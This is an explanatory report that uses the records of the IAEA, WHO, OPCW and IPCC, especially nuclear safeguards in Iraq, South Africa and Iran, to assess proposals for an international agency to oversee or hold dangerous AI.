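# What the records of the IAEA, WHO, OPCW and IPCC show about international stewardship of dangerous AI

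## What are these agencies, and what would AI stewardship ask of them?

Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the World Health Organization (WHO), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to deal with technical dangers that cross borders. The IAEA, in Vienna, promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. WHO, in Geneva, coordinates the response to epidemics, among many other things. The OPCW, in The Hague, verifies the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Scientists assess the published work on climate change for the IPCC, and governments then approve the summaries. The IPCC does no inspections or research of its own.

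Since 2023, people who want an international agency for artificial intelligence have cited these bodies, especially the IAEA, as models. How useful they are as models depends on how well they have performed, and judging that requires knowing who decides what inside each one.

### Who decides what

The IAEA had 182 members in September 2026, including Timor-Leste, which its General Conference had just admitted, according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member*. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, counts 193 members in the OPCW. WHO had 194 before the United States and Argentina tried to leave. The United States announced on 22 January 2026 that its withdrawal was complete, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), but WHO considers it incomplete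 until the country pays its debts, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. Argentina also gave notice, and the other members left its legal status open, according to *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026).

| | IAEA | WHO | OPCW | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1957 | 1948 | 1997 | 1988 |
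| Members | 182, counting Timor-Leste | 194 before the disputed exits of the United States and Argentina | 193 | 195 |
| Governing organ | Board of Governors (35 states), above it a General Conference of all members | World Health Assembly of all members, with an Executive Board of 34 | Conference of the States Parties, with an Executive Council of 41 | The Panel: all member governments in plenary |
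| What the secretariat may do alone | Inspect under a state's agreement with the agency; report non-compliance to the Board | Declare an international health emergency, after hearing an expert committee; ask a state to verify an outbreak | Carry out routine inspections and report the results | Organise the process (outside scientists write the reports) |
| What needs the states' decision | Finding a state in non-compliance and reporting it to the Security Council (majority); the budget (two-thirds) | The budget, the choice of Director-General, new health regulations | The budget, suspending a member's rights, referring a grave case to the UN; a three-quarters vote can stop a challenge inspection | Report outlines and the line-by-line approval of summaries, by consensus |
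| Who can enforce | The agency can cut its own assistance and suspend a member's rights; only the Security Council can order UN sanctions or force | Nobody: its emergency advice does not bind states | Members can suspend a state's rights; only the Security Council can order UN sanctions or force | Nobody: it makes no rules to enforce |

It helps to think of each agency as two actors, though news reports often refer to "the IAEA" or "WHO" as one. The first is the secretariat, made up of the agency's head and permanent professional staff, including inspectors and epidemiologists. The second is the membership, the states that make decisions through a board, council or assembly. Their delegates answer to their own governments. An IAEA Board resolution on Iran (2026) reflects this division when it reaffirms the Board's "strong support for the Director General and the Secretariat".

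The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, sets out how a case passes from inspectors to diplomats. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must send the report to the Board. The Board then decides, by a majority of those present and voting, whether non-compliance has occurred. If it has, the Board calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The inspectors' finding therefore has no formal consequence until diplomats have voted on it. The Statute also sets no deadline for the Board's report. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, but the resolution sending that finding to the Security Council came only in September 2026 (The Express Tribune, 2026).

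The Board's membership therefore matters. Thirteen of the 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22, taking geography into account. This gives the countries with the biggest nuclear industries a more or less permanent place among the judges. Wasil and colleagues expect the designers of an AI body to face the same choice, since they would have to give the leading AI powers some special role while representing everyone else.

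WHO's head has more freedom in one respect. Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (a PHEIC, WHO's formal alert) without a vote of the member states, but the declaration doesn't oblige any state to act. The IPCC's small secretariat has far less freedom. It makes no findings of its own, and because governments approve the summaries by consensus, a single delegation can hold up a sentence. Governing organs can also decline to decide. WHO's Executive Board was expected in February 2026 to advise the Assembly on the American and Argentine exits, but it avoided the subject. Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026) noted that Israel was the only board member to comment on the American exit.

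### The Security Council and the veto

The IAEA and the OPCW can impose only weak penalties themselves. They can suspend a member's rights, as the OPCW's members did with Syria, and the IAEA can also stop giving a member technical help. Anything stronger must come from individual states or the UN Security Council. Wasil and colleagues describe the IAEA as having no authority to act directly and as providing information to those who can.

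The Council has fifteen members. Ten serve two-year terms, and five sit permanently: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under the UN Charter the Council can impose sanctions or authorise military force, and every UN member must then comply, carrying out the sanctions through its own national law. A decision of that kind needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from any permanent member. That one negative vote is the veto. (A permanent member that merely abstains does not block anything.)

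No member of the IAEA's Board has such a veto. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Board's Iran resolution of September 2026 passed with 23 votes in favour, three against and eight abstentions. Russia and China cast two of the three votes against. In the Security Council, either of them alone could block any new sanctions that the resolution was meant to lead to. The inspectors' finding and the Board's vote would then still stand, but the Council would impose no new penalty.

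Permanent members can also use the veto to protect themselves. This has mattered much less for nuclear inspection than it would for AI. The five permanent members are also the five states that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so the inspectors' hard cases are in other countries. But most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI agency that relied on the Security Council would depend on two of the states it most needed to watch.

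### How the comparison entered the AI debate

Scholars were comparing AI with nuclear technology before 2023. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI, several of them from the 2010s. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the creation of the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate, according to the historian Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. On 22 May he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever put the idea in writing in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post whose central proposal is that the world will eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test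 compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment and levels of security. Companies could begin voluntarily, national governments could follow, and smaller models would stay outside the scheme. Altman repeated the comparison on a world tour in June, as RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) notes.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea on 12 June, in answer to a question from the Associated Press reporter Edith Lederer at a press briefing that was mostly about hate and lies on social media. Her story, *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a ‘monster’ of hate and lies* (Lederer, 2023), led with the briefing's main subject. The UN transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, shows that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he praised as a solid, knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions, "even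 if limited". Pressed on how the new agency would work, he replied that only member states could create it. The next month, he told the Security Council that the IPCC and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, were also possible models, IISD reported.

OpenAI proposed an agency with more power than the IAEA. It could restrict the deployment of an AI system, whereas the IAEA can only inspect a state's own nuclear programme, report what it finds, and wait for others to act. The agencies Guterres listed as models also do quite different jobs. An IPCC for AI would write assessments but would not inspect data centres. "An international AI agency" can therefore mean a body that assesses or one that inspects, and the evidence about one may have little bearing on the other.

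### Overseeing and holding

The largest difference in what an agency might do is between overseeing a dangerous capability and holding it.

Overseeing means checking and reporting on something that someone else owns and runs. Suppose a company trains a frontier AI system, one of the most capable of its time, in its own data centre. Inspectors from an international agency count the chips, look at the training records, test whether the system can help someone break into a power grid, and report what they find, but the company keeps the system. OpenAI's inspecting authority is mostly of this kind.

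Holding means physical or operational control of the thing itself. The agency would keep the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system; anyone who copies them has the system) on its own guarded machines, and companies or governments would apply to use them. The same OpenAI post also suggests something close to this, a joint project set up by major governments that many current efforts would join. It leaves open who would control the result.

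Holding has a nuclear precedent on paper. In 1946 the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to the UN, would have given an international organisation control of fissionable raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz reports a common reading that it failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A trace of the idea survives in the IAEA's Statute. Members may hand nuclear material to the agency, which must then protect it against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure" and distribute it so that no one country or region has a large concentration. The Statute specifies that the agency's "staff" includes guards.

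An overseer fails when a violation goes unnoticed or people notice and do nothing, whereas a holder fails when the dangerous thing gets out, a government takes it by force, or the holder's own management misuses it. A good record at inspection is therefore weak evidence of how well a body would hold something dangerous. The four bodies are known almost entirely for overseeing, or for assessment and raising the alarm, which are even less like holding.

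### The argument, and how to test it

People who cite these agencies, whether as a promise or as a warning, are relying on an inference that they seldom write out. It has three premises:

1. Stewardship of AI needs tasks that these bodies perform.
2. Their record shows how well such tasks get done.
3. What shaped that record would also shape an AI body.

If all three hold, an AI agency would probably do well where these bodies did well and fail where they failed.

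The agencies' tasks do seem comparable to those of overseeing AI. An AI agency would have to account for sensitive equipment, as the IAEA accounts for uranium. It might have to raise an alarm on incomplete evidence, as WHO does, or establish who carried out an attack, a job the OPCW has had in Syria. Somebody would also have to state what scientists agree on about the risks, as the IPCC does for climate change. The agencies' tasks have much less in common with holding AI.

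The premise about the record needs some yardsticks, because "the agency failed" can mean several things.

Competence here means that the secretariat answers the technical question correctly and in time to be useful, given its access and money. Later evidence from outside the agency, such as an opened archive, a defector or a second inspection, can test this by confirming or overturning the staff's conclusions. But a failure exposed this way isn't always the staff's fault. For example, Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. This counts against the inspection system, but reflects on the inspectors only if they had a right to look in the places concerned.

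Independence means that the staff, not governments, decide what the evidence shows. Under the IAEA Statute, staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency", but the Director General is "subject to the control of the Board of Governors", which consists of governments. These clauses protect staff from any single government, but not from governments acting together. A published finding is a visible sign of independence if it hurts a state with real power over the agency's budget or its head's job, whereas findings against poor states or those with few allies prove very little.

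Politicization means that someone alters, delays, suppresses or selectively uses a technical finding or procedure to serve a state's interest. Its sign is a discrepancy with no technical explanation, such as a sentence in the experts' draft that is missing from the published version, or a rule that the agency applies to one country but waives for another country's ally. An accusation does not count as a sign, even though Iran's mission in Vienna called the Board's decision "a political resolution" after the September vote, as quoted in The Express Tribune. The decision was political in the sense that diplomats voted on it, but the Board exists for that purpose. Showing politicization would require evidence that someone had distorted the inspectors' findings to fit the vote, or that the Board had let a similar case pass.

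An agency can be competent and independent, and free of politicization, and still achieve nothing, because a powerful state has vetoed the follow-up, shut out the inspectors, stopped paying or left. This is great-power obstruction, and it calls for a separate entry in the ledger. (There is also a risk of gloom in the choice of cases. Crises become famous when something goes wrong, while decades of uneventful inspection produce no headlines.)

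Critics of the comparison have their strongest case against the remaining premise, that the same forces would act on an AI body. Hatz lists their objections: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies build it, experts disagree about the risks, and it changes fast. She replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, since learning that a nuclear arrangement would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right, but it supports studying the agencies' records more than it supports making forecasts from them.

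The forecast's premise is fairly strong for political forces and shakier for technical ones. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, observes that states adopted the instruments against nuclear proliferation that they could agree to, not the most foolproof ones. Governments would likewise decide whether an AI agency exists, what it may see and who pays for it. A government's refusal to admit inspectors would also have much the same effect whatever they came to inspect. On the technical side, Guterres admitted at his June briefing that states and international organisations find it hard to compete with the technology platforms in scientific and technical knowledge, so an AI secretariat might at first know much less than the people it was inspecting. And skill at measuring enriched uranium tells us little about whether anyone could measure the danger in a set of model weights.

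## How do nuclear inspections work, and what did Iraq show?

IAEA inspectors do a great deal of bookkeeping. A state that has renounced nuclear weapons under the non-proliferation treaty signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. Safeguards are the accounting, surveillance and inspection measures the agency uses to try to detect whether a state has diverted nuclear material. The model text for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities.

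The five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons do not have to accept these checks. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), each has made a voluntary offer under which its government lists some civil facilities or material and the agency chooses which of these to inspect. The system therefore constrains Japan or Brazil much more than it constrains the United States or China.

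### From the declaration to the yearly conclusion

A state must first declare all its nuclear material under safeguards, in a report due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, it reports each change in its stocks within 30 days of the end of the month. The agency uses these reports to keep its own ledger, and compares one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports.

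The state also gives the IAEA design information for each nuclear facility, covering its layout, the form and flow of the nuclear material, and the operator's accounting methods. Inspectors visit to check that the facility matches this description, and they have the right to do so until it is decommissioned. They use the design information to divide the site into accounting areas and choose where to take measurements.

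Then comes the counting. Fuel assemblies for a reactor are separate, numbered objects, so the number missing should be zero. Inspectors don't have to measure every item, and the IAEA has a formula for how many they should pick at random:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of items in the store, D is the fewest items a state would have to empty to get the amount it wants, and β is the agency's accepted chance of missing the diversion. Suppose a store has 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 8 kg, which would require the state to empty four cans. Inspectors must check 88 cans to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four, but only 11 to have a 20% chance. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary lists 90% and 20% as the agency's "high" and "low" levels, so "the inspectors checked the store" could mean that they checked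 88 cans or 11. The calculation assumes that the state empties whole cans. If it skims a little from each one, inspectors need precise measurements of the contents to notice.

Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material. A seal is a loop, often of metal wire or optical fibre, that nobody can remove without leaving a trace. Some seals record every opening and closing electronically. Seals and cameras are meant to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is and how much there is. A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone took anything, but inspectors may have to measure the contents again. If they can't get to the material, as later happened in Iran, the gap in the record remains.

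Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although they may make some visits unannounced. They examine the records, take measurements and check the instruments. On routine visits they may go only to the "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed. The agreements also cap the time spent on routine inspections, at 50 person-days a year for a reactor, and a state can refuse individual inspectors the agency proposes.

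Environmental sampling can show what the accounts leave out. An inspector wipes a surface with an ultraclean cotton cloth while an assistant handles everything else, to avoid contaminating it. Before entering, the team may also swipe its own hands and clothing, so that the laboratory can tell whether the inspectors carried particles in. Analysts then measure the isotopes in single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. If a plant has declared only uranium for power reactors, a particle of highly enriched uranium means that the state has some explaining to do. (It may have an innocent answer, such as secondhand equipment.)

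Once a year, the agency draws a conclusion about each state with a safeguards agreement. Staff compare the state's reports with inspection results and outside information, including satellite images, trade records and tips from other governments. An internal committee reviews their findings, and the conclusions go into an annual Safeguards Implementation Report. If a state has accepted the agency's wider powers of access, staff may draw the IAEA's "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Without those powers, the conclusion covers only the material the state has declared. The agency does not claim absolute assurance in either case.

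### How much can go missing unnoticed?

The agency measures possible losses of nuclear material in "significant quantities." One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. It differs from a critical mass, the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for material lost during manufacture. People later used the same unit to describe the size of Iran's stockpile.

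| Material | One significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
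| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235. The times in the third column apply to a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs. The goals in the last column come from the 2001 glossary, which allows longer intervals in states where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared activity.

The first two rows show that the goals can fall short of the glossary's principle that detection should take about as long as conversion. A state with plutonium metal could finish the parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the one-month goal ran out. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as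 such.

Large plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid raise a harder problem. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, so there are no numbered objects to count. Inspectors have to strike a balance between what came in and what went out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel and ships 7,900 kg. It should then have 400 kg left according to its books. The operator measures 360 kg, so 40 kg, or five significant quantities, is unaccounted for.

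A gap in the plutonium balance may also be just measurement error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% in a reprocessing plant's balance. On 8,000 kg, about the yearly capacity planned for Japan's Rokkasho plant, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A gap of 40 kg would be half the expected error. The operator might have lost some plutonium in the pipes, measured badly or diverted enough for five bombs, and inspectors can't tell which from the balance alone.

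The 1% is a standard deviation, so larger errors will sometimes occur by chance, and inspectors have to set the alarm threshold high enough to limit false alarms. If the agency accepts a false alarm in one year out of twenty, it can raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds about 130 kg. A state that took 8 kg would then trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a state that took nothing. The loss would have to be about 235 kg for this test to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

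That is why inspectors at such plants don't wait for the annual balance. They may watch the work almost continuously, with cameras and radiation detectors running when nobody is there. Balancing the accounts more often also helps. If the same 1% applied to a month's material, the error would shrink to about 7 kg, less than one significant quantity. A state could still take a little every month, so the agency also looks at trends and running totals. But the accounts will contain some measurement error even when the staff are honest and the government cooperates.

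The method also depends on the fact that plutonium cannot be copied, so removing a kilogram from a store leaves a kilogram less there. Someone can copy an AI system's weights and leave the original intact, so a stock count would not reveal the copying.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq before 1991

All of these calculations begin with what the state has declared. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. The declared material was where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium in other buildings at the centre and at other sites.

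The programme came to light after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers to search the country. An official history of the agency, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?*, concedes that the programme had run undetected for several years, "perhaps a decade", and describes the discovery as the most serious threat to the credibility of safeguards since they began. The IAEA's April report to the Security Council (IAEA 2003) recorded no indications that Iraq had achieved its goal of producing a nuclear weapon.

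The inspectors correctly did the job the agency gave them. On routine visits, they had no right to enter the building next door. The IAEA later acknowledged that its system had focused mainly on what states declared, so most of the blame lies with the system. But the agency's leadership and Board can't blame the legal texts alone, because the agreements had always covered all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, and already provided for special inspections. The agency had never really tried to use these powers to find hidden work.

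### The reforms

A special inspection adds visits to the routine ones or gives inspectors access to more information and places. The IAEA may ask for one if it considers the state's information, including its explanations, insufficient for the agency to do its job. The state and the agency must then consult at once, but access to additional places requires the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the inspectors can take the matter to the Board, which may declare that action is urgent and essential, but they can't enter by force. The Board reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections in 1992, and North Korea refused one the following year.

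In 1992 the Board also changed when states must report new nuclear facilities. Code 3.1, a clause in the detailed arrangements attached to each safeguards agreement, had required a state to send preliminary design information only 180 days before it brought nuclear material into a new facility. A government could legally build an entire enrichment plant before telling anyone. Under the modified Code 3.1, it must inform the agency as soon as it decides to build or authorises construction, whichever comes first. This gives inspectors years to examine a facility that they might otherwise have first heard about when it was nearly finished. And if someone discovers an unreported construction site, the state can no longer reply that its report isn't due yet.

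The larger reform needed new legal authority. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in May 1997 the Board approved a Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must declare not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is present, the buildings at its nuclear sites, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment. This makes a hidden programme harder to run, because the state must also conceal the workshops and suppliers and keep its false declarations consistent.

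The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to any place on a declared nuclear site, to make sure that it has no undeclared material, and to other places, to resolve a question or an inconsistency. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, but they can give two hours or less when they are already on the site for another inspection. They can take environmental samples during these visits. A state may ask for "managed access" to protect commercial or military secrets, for example by covering a piece of equipment, provided that the inspectors can still check what they came to check.

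The protocol does not let inspectors go anywhere at any time. They may not check a state's expanded declaration "mechanistically or systematically". A state that cannot provide access to certain locations must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in some other way, which leaves much open to dispute. Before inspectors can sample a wide area to look for an unknown plant, the Board must approve the method and the agency must consult the state. Above all, each state decides whether to adopt the protocol, and a government planning a secret programme has a reason to refuse.

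Even so, the reforms changed the work considerably. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), in a study of what they call safeguards culture, conclude that the most significant changes in the system came after 1991 and altered the philosophy of verification as well as the inspectors' activities. Inspectors had mostly checked whether each facility's accounts were right. Since then they have also had to ask whether what they know about the country as a whole makes sense. The IAEA drew its first broader conclusion in 1999. Where it has drawn one, it can reduce routine checks at some facilities, which rewards the state for openness.

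### What inspectors found in 2003

After 1991 the IAEA's inspectors dismantled what remained of Iraq's nuclear programme. They left in 1998, during a confrontation in which the United States and Britain opposed Iraq. American intelligence had used the UN's inspections, which made the confrontation more bitter. There were no inspections for the next four years. In November 2002 the Security Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and gave the inspectors very broad rights of access. Inspections resumed on 27 November, according to the United Nations.

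On 7 March 2003, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 they had never visited before. His statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, also describes how they collected air samples every week and drove radiation detectors about 2,000 km in three weeks, through military camps, factories and residential areas. At first, Iraqi scientists had insisted on taping their interviews and keeping the tapes. By March, two had spoken in private with no recording.

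Most of the report dealt with three suspicions, all of which bore on the argument for war.

The IAEA investigated high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, possibly for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for copying an artillery rocket, but the tolerances it had asked for seemed finer than a rocket would need. The agency assembled a team of centrifuge manufacturing experts and obtained design documents, purchase records and committee minutes. It traced the original dimensions to measurements that Iraqis had made before 1987 on a few imported rockets. The early copies had worked badly, and successive committees had changed the specifications. The team concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

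Inspectors also investigated magnets, which centrifuges need. They traced the ones Iraq had already acquired to missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones. None of the magnets Iraq had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing. ElBaradei was more guarded on this issue, telling the Council that Iraq probably had people who could make suitable magnets, so the agency would keep watching the equipment.

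The remaining suspicion was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Several states had supplied documents that appeared to record a sale. The IAEA compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded, with outside experts agreeing, that the documents were "not authentic". This was an unusually clear test of the staff's independence, because the agency told the Security Council in public that evidence from governments on a question of war and peace was false.

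ElBaradei concluded that three months of intrusive inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". But he warned that verification always left some uncertainty, and that Iraq's past behaviour called for continued monitoring. At the same meeting Hans Blix, who led the UN's separate inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years.

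The inspectors did not get those months. UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told* reported that they left on 17 March with their nuclear finding unchanged. The American-led invasion began within days. The Iraq Survey Group, a search team sent by the United States and its allies, later confirmed the inspectors' finding when it concluded that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme after 1991.

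The inspectors had been badly wrong about Iraq before 1991, but that was not strong evidence against their finding in 2003, because they had worked under very different conditions. Before 1991 they saw the places that Iraq showed them, whereas in 2003 they chose where to go and had twelve years of detailed knowledge to draw on. Inspectors who never found anything would also have been right in 2003, since there was nothing to find, but these inspectors also had to explain the tubes and the Niger documents. Later evidence could have overturned their explanations and did not.

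Few states will accept inspections as intrusive as those in Iraq, which accepted them under the threat of invasion. ElBaradei thought outside pressure might partly explain Iraq's better cooperation in the last weeks. The IAEA's finding also didn't stop the war. The United States, the agency's largest contributor and a permanent member of the Security Council, invaded without waiting for the inspectors to finish. The inspections were among the IAEA's best work in competence and independence, but the agency had no means of making a powerful member act on what it had found.

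### South Africa

South Africa's government had already disarmed and wanted inspectors to confirm it. The country had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the non-proliferation treaty in 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk revealed their existence only in March 1993. By then, inspectors had been checking the country's declared nuclear material for more than a year. They now had to establish whether it had built exactly six weapons and what had happened to the uranium.

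South Africa gave the inspectors old operating records from the plant that had enriched the uranium, let them visit the former weapons sites and made staff available for interviews. The inspectors worked out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced and compared this with the amount South Africa had declared. They also watched South Africa disable two shafts it had dug in the Kalahari desert for a nuclear test. In September 1993 the agency reported that it had found no sign of weapons components that South Africa had not destroyed or converted to other uses.

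The uncertainty in the plutonium balance was even greater here, because the inspectors were reconstructing years of production that they had never seen. If a plant had made 1,000 kg of highly enriched uranium, a 3% error in its records would be 30 kg, enough to matter for a bomb. The conclusion was credible because inspectors could check the records against the buildings, the material and what the people who had done the work told them, and could come back with more questions. A government with something to hide would have had good reason to refuse much of that access. South Africa's record therefore shows that inspectors can verify disarmament well once a state has chosen it, as de Klerk's government had before they arrived.

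## What did inspectors achieve in Iran, and why did they lose access?

Iran never opened its nuclear records to inspectors as South Africa did, or accepted searches like those in Iraq in 2002 and 2003. It cooperated in part, and the access it gave inspectors varied with its relations with the United States and Europe. It has always denied wanting a bomb. IAEA inspectors still did some very precise work there, but by November 2026 they could enter only one site, a power station at Bushehr that runs on Russian fuel.

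### The exposure of Natanz and the first referral

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Under the old reporting rule, Iran did not yet have to give the agency design information on Natanz, because it had brought no nuclear material there. But over the next year inspectors found work that Iran should have reported, including processing imported uranium and experimenting with separating plutonium. Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 in 2003. That December it signed an Additional Protocol, which it applied for just over two years without ratifying it.

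In February 2006, according to Newsday, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. Iran stopped applying the protocol the same month, and inspectors lost the powers they most needed to find undeclared plants. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions, which ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions when it did not. Russia and China could have vetoed any of them but let them all pass. Iran continued enriching, and inspectors continued to visit the declared plants and measure their output.

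In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about a plant inside a mountain at Fordow, days before the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had discovered it. Inspectors have not discovered any of Iran's three enrichment sites themselves. An opposition group exposed Natanz, Western intelligence found Fordow, and Iran declared the third, at Isfahan, in 2025.

### What the 2015 deal let inspectors see

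In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for the lifting of sanctions. The agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), capped enrichment at 3.67%, enough for power reactors. Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. That much gas holds about 203 kg of uranium, including about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, which is a tenth of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. Iran also had to stop enriching at Fordow, remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and rebuild the Arak reactor so that it would make little plutonium. The main limits on enrichment were due to expire after ten or fifteen years.

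The deal let inspectors see much more than an ordinary safeguards agreement does. Iran resumed applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1. Inspectors could also monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, track uranium from the mines onward, and use instruments that measured enrichment continuously. If Iran refused them access to a suspicious site, a commission of the deal's eight participants could settle the matter with five votes, and no single government had a veto. The whole procedure could take at most 24 days.

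Inspection worked well in Iran for as long as the Iranian and US governments both wanted the nuclear deal. From January 2016 the agency reported to its Board every quarter on Iran's compliance. Iran slightly exceeded its heavy-water limit twice in 2016, but inspectors found that it kept to the limits on enrichment and on its uranium stock. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal anyway in May 2018. He objected to its expiry dates and to its omission of issues such as missiles, and no inspection result could have resolved either objection. Iran stayed within the enrichment limits for about another year, then began to exceed them openly.

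### Losing count of the centrifuges

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1, and ended the deal's extra monitoring. Inspectors could still enter the declared plants and measure the uranium there, but they could no longer visit the workshops where Iran made, assembled and tested centrifuges. Cameras kept running under a temporary arrangement, with Iran holding the recordings. Later that year Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Board in remarks quoted by the Crisis Group that Iran was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge. Since then the agency has been unable to say how many centrifuges Iran has, and a government could install uncounted centrifuges in an unmonitored building.

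This became more serious in April 2021, when Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 60%, a plant must remove about 988 of the other atoms (ignoring losses along the way). To reach 90%, which is weapons grade, it must remove only about four more. A small hidden plant supplied with 60% uranium could therefore enrich it to weapons grade. Grossi wrote in his report of 4 June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the non-proliferation treaty has produced and accumulated uranium enriched to 60%.

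The legal case against Iran grew out of much older nuclear work. Inspectors had been asking since 2019 about traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared. Iran kept them out of two of these places until August 2020, when it agreed to let them take environmental samples, according to the Crisis Group. Grossi gave the Board a full assessment on 31 May 2025, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). He reported that Iran had offered no technically credible explanation for undeclared material and activities at three sites: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency judged that these sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, but it could not establish where all the material had gone.

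### June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate fully over these places since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

That same day, Iran told the agency about its new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate inspection. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the agency cancelled the visit. Inspectors have never seen the plant. Grossi reported in February, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was.

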